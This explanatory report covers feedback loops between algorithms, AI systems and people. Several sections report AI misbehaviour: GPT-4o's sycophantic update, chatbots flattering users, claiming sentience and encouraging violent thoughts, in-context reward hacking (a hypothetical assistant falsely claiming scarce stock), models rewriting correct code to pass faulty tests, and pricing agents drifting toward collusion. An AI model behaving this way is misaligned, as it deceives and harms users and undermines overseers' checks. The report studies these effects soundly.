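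Stray and colleagues extended the technique to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as feeds that promoted constructive posts or added news from vetted sources. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap in party feelings by 1.5 points. This gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction was equal to roughly two and a half years of growth. On the study's main index of polarisation, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between people.

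This effect only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and the study had ten main outcomes, which makes a chance result more likely. But the researchers had committed to the analysis in advance, and the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction. The alternatives also had drawbacks. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, although it rose by 19 on X, and participants reported slightly worse experiences.

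Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm on 4,965 users for seven weeks in 2023. They randomly assigned each user to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who were switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The switch also moved views on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Affective polarisation did not change in either group.

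A feedback loop through the accounts people follow may explain the difference. X's algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow such accounts. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off does not unfollow those accounts. However, the data on whom people followed covered only 556 of the users who had started on the chronological feed. Those users had also chosen a setting that most people leave alone, so they may react differently for reasons the researchers could not measure.

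### Why the simulations show stronger loops

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Chaney and colleagues counted the items people used, and Salganik and colleagues counted downloads. Most of the field experiments measured changes in people's feelings about political parties, which are much harder to change. A ranking can strongly influence which songs become hits without changing how people feel about political parties.

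The experiments may also have been too short. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a statement about Gauthier and colleagues' study, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. This is plausible, but duration cannot be the whole explanation. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect within ten days, and the effect Stray and colleagues found after several months was no larger, although the feeds differed. The participants' earlier years on a platform may matter more than the length of the trial. If people keep following accounts that an algorithm once suggested, much of its influence remains after they switch to a chronological feed.

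Effects on people outside the treated group are harder to rule out. A participant's friends keep their old feeds and post as before. Politicians and journalists have no reason to change their style for a few thousand volunteers, and the platform's next model still learns mostly from everyone else. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to do more, partly because less polarised users share less polarising material. If this feedback had a loop gain of 0.5, the 1.5-point change would double to 3 points. Nobody has measured the gain, so the small trials (whose limitations a later section covers) cannot be used to estimate the platform-wide effect.

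The political loops may also be weak. Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, and only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier Facebook study in which users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. People also form views of the parties from family, television and events, which feeds don't control.

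The experiments that found no effect may have missed a small one. The earlier study, by Nyhan and colleagues, could rule out only changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the effect on Stray and colleagues' index was less than a quarter of that size. For feelings about parties, a weak loop is consistent with both results. There is better evidence for a stronger loop in the accounts people follow, where seven weeks of ranking changed what users would see even after they turned the ranking off.

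## Chatbots that learn from users and change their judgement

A chatbot's developer can train it on users' reactions, much as a social media platform trains its feed on clicks. This could create a feedback loop in which people's reactions shape the next version of the model, and the model's answers shape people's judgement, including their judgement of what a good answer is. Researchers have evidence for both effects but have mostly studied them separately.

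### The GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

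OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers that score well on several reward signals more likely. These signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The result depends on how much weight each signal has.

Changing the weights given to accuracy and user approval can change which answer scores higher, even if both signals still measure the same things. Suppose, as an invented example, that a frank answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.7 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.78 to 0.66. If accuracy counts for 40% and approval for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.74.

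The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believes they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI does not report removing the changes one at a time, so its account cannot show how much each contributed.

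The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks before release. Its offline evaluations, which are component-level tests, generally looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The company released the update because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

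The user trial was a weaker check than it looks. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, whether its answers have become better or just more flattering. The evaluation therefore had the same flaw as the training, much as the health-care algorithm looked accurate when judged by cost.

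The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This response was a balancing loop run by the company's staff. It worked quickly because the change was sudden and easy to notice. A model that became slightly more flattering with each of ten updates might never have prompted a correction. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

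### A small bias passed from people to a network and back

The most detailed evidence for the other half of the loop comes from a task with a known right answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants judged 53% of all the sets to be more sad. The bias came mostly from the early trials and shrank with practice.

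The researchers then trained a neural network on the group's 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, again evenly balanced. The network classified 65% of them as more sad.

To find out why the bias had grown, the researchers retrained the network on answers with different amounts of noise. Bias in the table is how far the share labelled "more sad" was above 50%, in percentage points.

| Answers used for training | Accuracy of answers | Bias of answers | Accuracy of network | Bias of network |
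|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct, except for 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' own | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random, with a slight lean to "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

In the last row, the labels are random, so the faces don't help predict them, and the only useful fact is that 53% of the labels are "more sad". A network that always gives this answer matches 53% of the labels, while one that gives it at random 53% of the time matches only 50.2%. The network therefore does best by always answering "more sad", which turns a slight bias in the labels into a total bias in its answers. The participants' answers were noisy enough to produce a milder version of this effect.

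The third row also shows how testing a component on its own could mislead. The network was slightly more accurate than the people it learned from (66% against 63%), but its bias was five times as large. A developer who compared only accuracy would have considered the network an improvement.

In the final stage, 50 new people did the task alone and called 49.9% of the sets more sad. In 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. More importantly, their initial answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, also drifted towards "more sad", averaging 56.3% over these trials and reaching 61% in the last block.

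Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the network. One group studied the first participants' answers, then judged new sets and called 54.8% of them more sad, which was not significantly different from the original 53%. Another group saw that group's answers, and the share of sets they called more sad rose only slightly, from 50.6% to 51.5%. When they disagreed with the answers they saw, they changed their own only 11% of the time.

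The difference came partly from the answers and partly from the label. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, participants reached 55.3% in the last block. When the researchers presented human answers as a network's, participants reached 54.6%. Both groups drifted, but less than the group that saw the network's answers correctly labelled.

The experiment follows only one pass through what the paper calls a feedback loop, because the last group's answers were not used to train a second network. The network was trained on answers with a bias of 3 points, and the people who used it showed a bias of about 6 points, or 11 by the last block. That is a loop gain of at least 2, and if it stayed that high, the bias would grow on every pass. But the gain could easily change between passes, because the network's share of the amplification depends on how noisy the answers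 are, and people working on their own corrected much of their bias with practice. Glickman and Sharot also did not test how long the effect lasts.

The same influence can improve people's judgement. In a task where participants estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right, an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong relative to participants' starting performance. This matters if users are expected to notice a biased system and discount its answers.

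Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed White men. After viewing these pictures, participants asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces chose a White man 38% of the time, up from 32% before. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. The participants made their choices soon after viewing the pictures, so the lasting effect may be smaller.

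### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

Flattery is harder to spot in personal advice, because there is no right answer to check against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on more than 11,000 prompts about people's actions and found that the models endorsed the actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters in 51% of cases.

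The human figure for those posts is 0% only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected more broadly that highly rated comments from strangers may be a poor guide to ordinary social life, where people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied that one thing people reasonably expect from an adviser is a judgement from someone with no stake in the dispute, and that paid online raters gave similar results. Both points seem fair. The comparison shows that chatbots are softer on users than strangers are, but not whether they are softer than friends would be.

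Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) state in a preprint with the same title that the GPT-4o version in these tests dates from November 2024. The model was therefore siding with people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong before the withdrawn update, which strengthened this tendency.

To measure the effect on users, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who got the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments with imagined disputes, the effects were 1.5 to 3 times as large. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted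 fault after critical answers, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. If developers train models on such ratings, the answers that make people less willing to apologise will also earn higher rewards. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already, but they did not test it by training a model on their participants' ratings. The GPT-4o case is better evidence that training on user feedback can make a model more flattering, although OpenAI is itself unsure of the causes.

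When people were told that an answer came from an AI, they trusted it less than the same text labelled as written by a person, but it changed their judgement just as much. In the faces experiment, however, the AI label increased the AI's influence. People may expect a machine to be better than a person at averaging faces but not at settling a family quarrel.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compare approval with disapproval, so some of the gap may come from critical chatbots making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison. In one of its studies, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective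 less. These outcomes differ from whether users feel in the right, so both sets of results can be true, but the newer ones suggest that flattery alone has less effect than the earlier gap implies.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations about personal matters with a chatbot. Users of the sycophantic version ended up 0.37 points closer, on a 7-point scale, to preferring the chatbot's advice over that of friends and family than users of the neutral version did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70). They did not spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not change. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so a product that remembers its users could have a different effect.

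When 500 other people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best but did not find its advice more useful. Such choices could cause the same kind of amplification as the noisy labels. If a developer rewarded a model only for being the favourite, and the model could not tell users apart, it would do best by flattering everyone, including the 45% who preferred something else.

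### Feedback within a single deployment

Retraining takes time, but a feedback loop can also run without changing the model. A language model responds to its *context*, the text it is given, which may include its own earlier output and the results of that output. Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to write a daily marketing email and shows it how many orders each previous email brought in. "Our sale ends on Friday" brings 20 orders and "Last chance" brings 30. The assistant continues the pattern, and by the second week, as a side effect of seeking more orders, it is falsely telling customers that stock has almost run out.

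In 2024, Pan and colleagues reported that language models can drift towards harmful side effects during a single deployment, without retraining. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that train models with rewards, cites their work for the term *in-context reward hacking*. Ordinary reward hacking happens during training, when a model learns to exploit a flaw in how it is scored. The exploitation that Pan and colleagues describe develops in the model's context and disappears when that context is cleared.

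This makes it hard to catch. A tester who reads the shop's first email will find nothing wrong, and neither will an investigator who tests the model after a complaint but starts with an empty history. The test has to include the customers' responses and run long enough for the pattern to develop. The shop could clear the history regularly, though the assistant would also lose the useful things it has learned, or score each email for honesty as well as orders.

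*COBALT* (2026), a later programming study, examines models that revise their code in response to test results, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Even the latest models at the time often changed correct code to satisfy the faulty tests. Training on examples with wrong feedback reduced this behaviour but did not remove it. The experiment supports the mechanism, since the feedback changed the models' output without changing the models. But it only indirectly supports what Pan and colleagues found about side effects, because spoiling a program is a different kind of harm from misleading a customer.

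### Long conversations and delusions

A similar loop can form within an ordinary conversation. Each answer and the user's reply become part of the context for the next answer, so if a chatbot agrees with one claim, that agreement is in its context when the user makes a stronger one. Clinicians and journalists have described conversations in which people came to believe that they had made a great scientific discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026) propose a loop in which a vulnerable user receives affirmation, spends more time with the chatbot and becomes worse off. They also say that researchers have not established a direct causal link between chatbots and the suicides and other severe harms in these reports.

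*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed case evidence. It covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

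These logs show that such conversations happen and what they contain, but not how common they are or whether the chatbot caused the delusions. Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusion. The study had no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as long and stayed well, so the 80% figure may partly reflect how chatbots talk to everyone. Another language model did most of the labelling, although it agreed with human reviewers about as closely as they agreed with one another.

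Moore and colleagues found that expressions of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. They acknowledge that these topics could keep people talking or could result from conversations that have already gone on too long. In a reinforcing loop, both would be true, and it would be difficult to separate the two effects using a log from one user.

Other case evidence has similar limits. Moore and colleagues cite a report by Pierre and colleagues on a single patient, and a review of psychiatric notes by Olsen and colleagues that identified 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Doctors can recognise a possible problem from such cases, but to estimate a chatbot's effect they also need to know how many similar people became ill without using one.

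Measured effects in larger groups are much milder. Hopkins and colleagues describe a four-week experiment with 981 people in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues assigned the type of chatbot at random, which supports a causal claim, but it found small changes in preferences and satisfaction and did not measure delusions.

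A trial of that size would probably miss a rare harm. Suppose, hypothetically, that a sycophantic chatbot caused a serious delusion in one user in 10,000 over three weeks. With about 340 people in the sycophantic group, the trial would have only a 3% chance of including a single case. Among 100 million users, there would be 10,000 cases. The mild average effects are therefore no evidence against the severe cases, which are themselves weak evidence about the average user.

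Researchers could not ethically give people at risk of psychosis a chatbot designed to agree with them, but they can test the chatbots themselves. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures chatbot behaviours linked to delusions. It argues that such tests need long conversations and realistic use by vulnerable people, which general collections of chat logs do not capture. Such tests would show how a model responds to a delusional user, but not whether its answers made the user worse.

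The GPT-4o update could also provide evidence, because users did not choose when the model became more sycophantic. OpenAI could compare their conversations before, during and after those few days without the self-selection that affects the case reports. The comparison would work best for quick effects, such as longer messages or greater certainty about a belief. A delusion that builds up over thousands of messages would probably take longer to develop than the update lasted.

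## Human supervisors as part of the system

Chatbots can shift the judgement of people who choose to consult them. Hospitals, banks and software companies rely on human judgement as a safeguard when they have an employee check an AI's output before anyone acts on it. The employee is then part of the system, and working with the AI can change how well they check its output.

Human review can catch fewer of an AI's errors than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose an AI misreads 4% of X-rays and a radiologist working alone misreads 10%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 0.4%. But some X-rays, such as blurred ones, are hard for both. If a quarter of the AI's errors are on images so poor that the radiologist would misread half of them, the share that both get wrong doubles to 0.8%, although the radiologist is as careful as before. The simple calculation also assumes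 that the radiologist never overrules a correct answer, and that people check an AI's reading as carefully and skilfully as they would read the image unaided.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to operators in industrial plants and cockpits when computers take over the routine work. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but they then leave operators to do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, to watch the machine, and to take over when it fails.

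People find it hard to monitor a display on which little happens. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on one for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

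Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade without use, and an operator who has only been monitoring lacks a feel for what the process is doing. In manually run plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get this feel, but an emergency leaves no time for that. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until the fault was out of control.

A company may install a computer because human judgement is not good enough, and then ask a person to judge whether the computer is right. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

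The half-hour limit applies most directly to jobs like the Tempe test-car operator's, who had to watch for rare failures. A radiologist who signs off on every image has more to do. But both can lose skills and may have to judge a machine that is usually better than they are.

### Automation bias, complacency and loss of skill

Three separate processes can weaken a human check. Take a doctor who reads mammograms with a program that marks suspicious areas:

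- *Automation bias* is giving the machine's answer too much weight against other evidence. The doctor sees a worrying shadow, but the program has not marked it, so she decides it is harmless.
- *Complacency* is checking less carefully because the machine is nearly always right. The doctor skims the image and never sees the shadow.
- *Loss of skill* is a decline in ability through lack of practice. The doctor can no longer recognise the shadow, even with the program off and her full attention on the image.

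Automation bias and loss of skill need different remedies. A warning that the program is unsure of an answer might reduce automation bias, but it would not restore a lost skill.

In the experiment with sad and happy faces, people changed about a third of the answers that a neural network disagreed with. This could be automation bias, although some of the switching was reasonable because the network was slightly more accurate than the people who had trained it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments that fit complacency better. Doctors moved their eyes less during bowel examinations when an AI was also looking for growths, and doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

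### A better model with a worse result

Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the model. For example, if a company replaces its model with one that makes half as many errors, the checker may trust the new model more and catch a smaller share of its errors.

| Per 10,000 cases | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 400 (4%) | 200 (2%) |
| Share the checker catches | 90% | 70% |
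| Errors caught | 360 | 140 |
| Errors that get through | 40 (0.4%) | 60 (0.6%) |

The new model would do better than the old one on any test of the model alone, yet 50% more errors reach the public. The checker would have to catch at least 80% of the new model's errors to keep that number from rising.

The company's records would probably not show the problem. Corrections fall from 360 to 140, a drop of 61%, so the model seems to have improved even more than it has. The checker gets the same impression, because a missed error looks like a correct answer. If the checker then trusts the model even more, this creates a reinforcing loop. The company could detect it by having a second person re-examine a random sample of approved cases without seeing the model's answers.

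### When teams do better than either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

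On average, the human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A hospital whose doctors work unaided could therefore gain from giving them an AI, while a company could lose accuracy by having people check an AI that is more accurate than they are.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

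| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. To estimate how much this could matter, assume that the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, and that the team was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. Under these assumptions, when only one of them was right about a bird, the team sided with that one 86% of the time. For hotel reviews it did so only 60% of the time, while always siding with the AI would have been right 69% of the time.

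The type of task mattered too. Teams lost accuracy when choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27) but seemed to gain when creating something such as a text or image (*g* = 0.19). This gain could be due to chance, though the difference between the two results probably isn't. Explaining the AI's answer or stating its confidence made no significant difference, despite the attention researchers have given to both.

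Results varied widely between experiments, all of which predate current models. As models overtake people at more tasks, adding a human check could more often produce worse results than using the AI alone. That is not always a reason to remove the person. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, and average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a person would stop a rare but disastrous error.

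### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

Researchers can test for loss of skill by seeing how people perform when the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues did this for colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

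Detection without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' skills.

But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it cannot show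 whether they rushed.

The examinations with the AI switched on add to this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, also below the original 28.4%, although this difference could be due to chance. Loss of skill alone would explain the lower rate only if the doctors had lost more than the AI added. A change in patients or workload could have lowered the rates both with and without the AI.

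If the AI did cause the decline, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused without the AI, which is closer to complacency than to a loss of skill. The decline could also distort trials of the AI. The AI looks helpful if its 25.3% detection rate is compared with the 22.4% rate without it in the same period, but not if it is compared with the 28.4% rate before the AI was introduced.

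Later evidence conflicts with this. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, but after its removal they did no better than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

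*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at one centre, also found no decline in performance in examinations without AI over three years. None of these studies randomly assigned doctors' exposure to AI, and they used different measures. Together they suggest that a large and general loss of skill within months is unlikely, but they don't show what happens to doctors who use AI every day for a decade.

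### Review as a bottleneck

A checker also needs enough time. Programmers usually submit their work as *pull requests*, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before the company merges them into its code. AI lets programmers write pull requests faster, but it doesn't give their colleagues more time to review them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI adoption was not random, and the researchers' more cautious estimate of the effect of AI alone is a 46% increase.

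The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because there were about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. The number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

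Coarse measures of quality changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the merge rate depends partly on how strict reviewers are, and a company reverses a bad change only after somebody notices the fault. With fewer people reading the code, a slow-acting fault could remain longer.

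The study did not measure defects, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They also could not measure how useful the extra code was. The company was unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on spending per developer, so other firms may see smaller gains.

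Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the data by contributor removed this gap. But for heavily automated contributors ("fleet operators"), review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to 40% in the projects that stayed active throughout, and to below 30% across all projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests made jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review.

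### Arrangements that may help

An organisation can start by measuring how well the person and the AI perform separately and as a team, since the experiments show that the best choice depends on all three results. Even in colonoscopy, where many trials have tested AI, *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports no consensus on how doctors and AI should work together.

One option is an *independent first judgement*, in which people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This makes them look at the case and gives the organisation a record of their unaided performance. The AI can still influence them over time. In the faces experiment, people always answered first, but their answers drifted towards the network's bias. Recording a first answer also takes longer. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still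 made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

*Selective referral* saves time by sending people only the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong. Suppose an AI with a 4% error rate can pick out the hardest fifth of cases, where it is wrong 18% of the time, and is wrong on only 0.5% of the rest. If a person checks only the hard cases and catches 90% of the errors, the errors they miss amount to 0.36% of all cases. Unchecked errors in the easy cases add another 0.4%, for a total of 0.76%. Checking every case would leave fewer errors only if the person still caught more than 81% of them.

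Referral also means that about one in six of the cases the checker sees contains an error, instead of one in 25, which should make it easier to stay alert. But referral depends on the AI recognising its difficult cases, and nobody sees the errors the AI makes when it is confident. He and colleagues recommend a version of referral for software, in which companies decide beforehand which changes can skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

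A company can also give the person and the AI different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that fixed this division in advance. On average, the teams did better than either the person or the AI alone (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results this could easily be chance. The bird experiment is a clearer success, and it needed only people who were good at the task, without dividing the work this way.

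Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period each shift, or by practising on a simulator. The Decoder reports that experts reacting to the Polish study also called for regular practice without AI. Yet the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. At the one centre where detection did not fall, half the examination units had no AI, so those doctors may also have had this kind of practice. A trial could test the remedy by having some doctors use AI every day and others only on alternate days, then comparing how both groups perform without it.

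## Pricing and trading algorithms that react to one another

Many sellers let software set their prices without anyone reviewing them before they take effect. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. When two rivals do this, each program's price becomes an input to the other, creating a feedback loop that neither company designed.

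Even simple pricing rules can go wrong this way. Suppose one bookseller's program always charges 1% less than its only rival. The rival has no copy in stock and would have to buy one from the first seller, so its program charges 25% more. Each round multiplies the prices by 0.99 × 1.25, a loop gain of about 1.24. A book that starts at $20 costs $168 after ten rounds and more than $1,400 after twenty. Both programs work as written, but together they produce a price that nobody will pay and neither seller wanted.

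Customers would eventually notice a $1,400 paperback, but they are less likely to notice if pricing programs learn to keep prices moderately high, as companies in a cartel do.

### A pricing game for two programs

Calvano and colleagues tested this possibility in a simulated market where two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both firms set a price at the same time, and customers buy one of the products or neither. Firm 1's share of the customers is

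e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices. Its profit is this share multiplied by (*p*₁ − 1), which gives the following results:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The firms' combined profit is highest when both charge 1.93, the price a monopolist would choose. But at that price, either firm can earn more for one period by undercutting the other. About 1.47 is the only price at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. Economists call this the Nash equilibrium of the one-period game, and it is used here as the competitive price.

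Each firm uses *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the firms could have charged in the last period and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of all future profit from charging that price in that situation, with profit one period later worth 5% less. After each period, the program updates only the cell it has just used:

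new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

If the old estimate for keeping the price high is 6.00, the profit is 0.34 and the best estimate in the next row is 6.40, the new estimate is 6.06. Undercutting might earn 0.41 but lead to a row whose best estimate is only 5.50, because the rival also charges less afterwards. Repeated updates would move the estimate for undercutting towards 5.6 and the estimate for the high price towards 6.4.

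The programs start by choosing prices at random and gradually switch to the price with the highest estimate. In the main experiment, they still choose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2% of the time after a million. They are not programmed to cooperate, and they cannot communicate.

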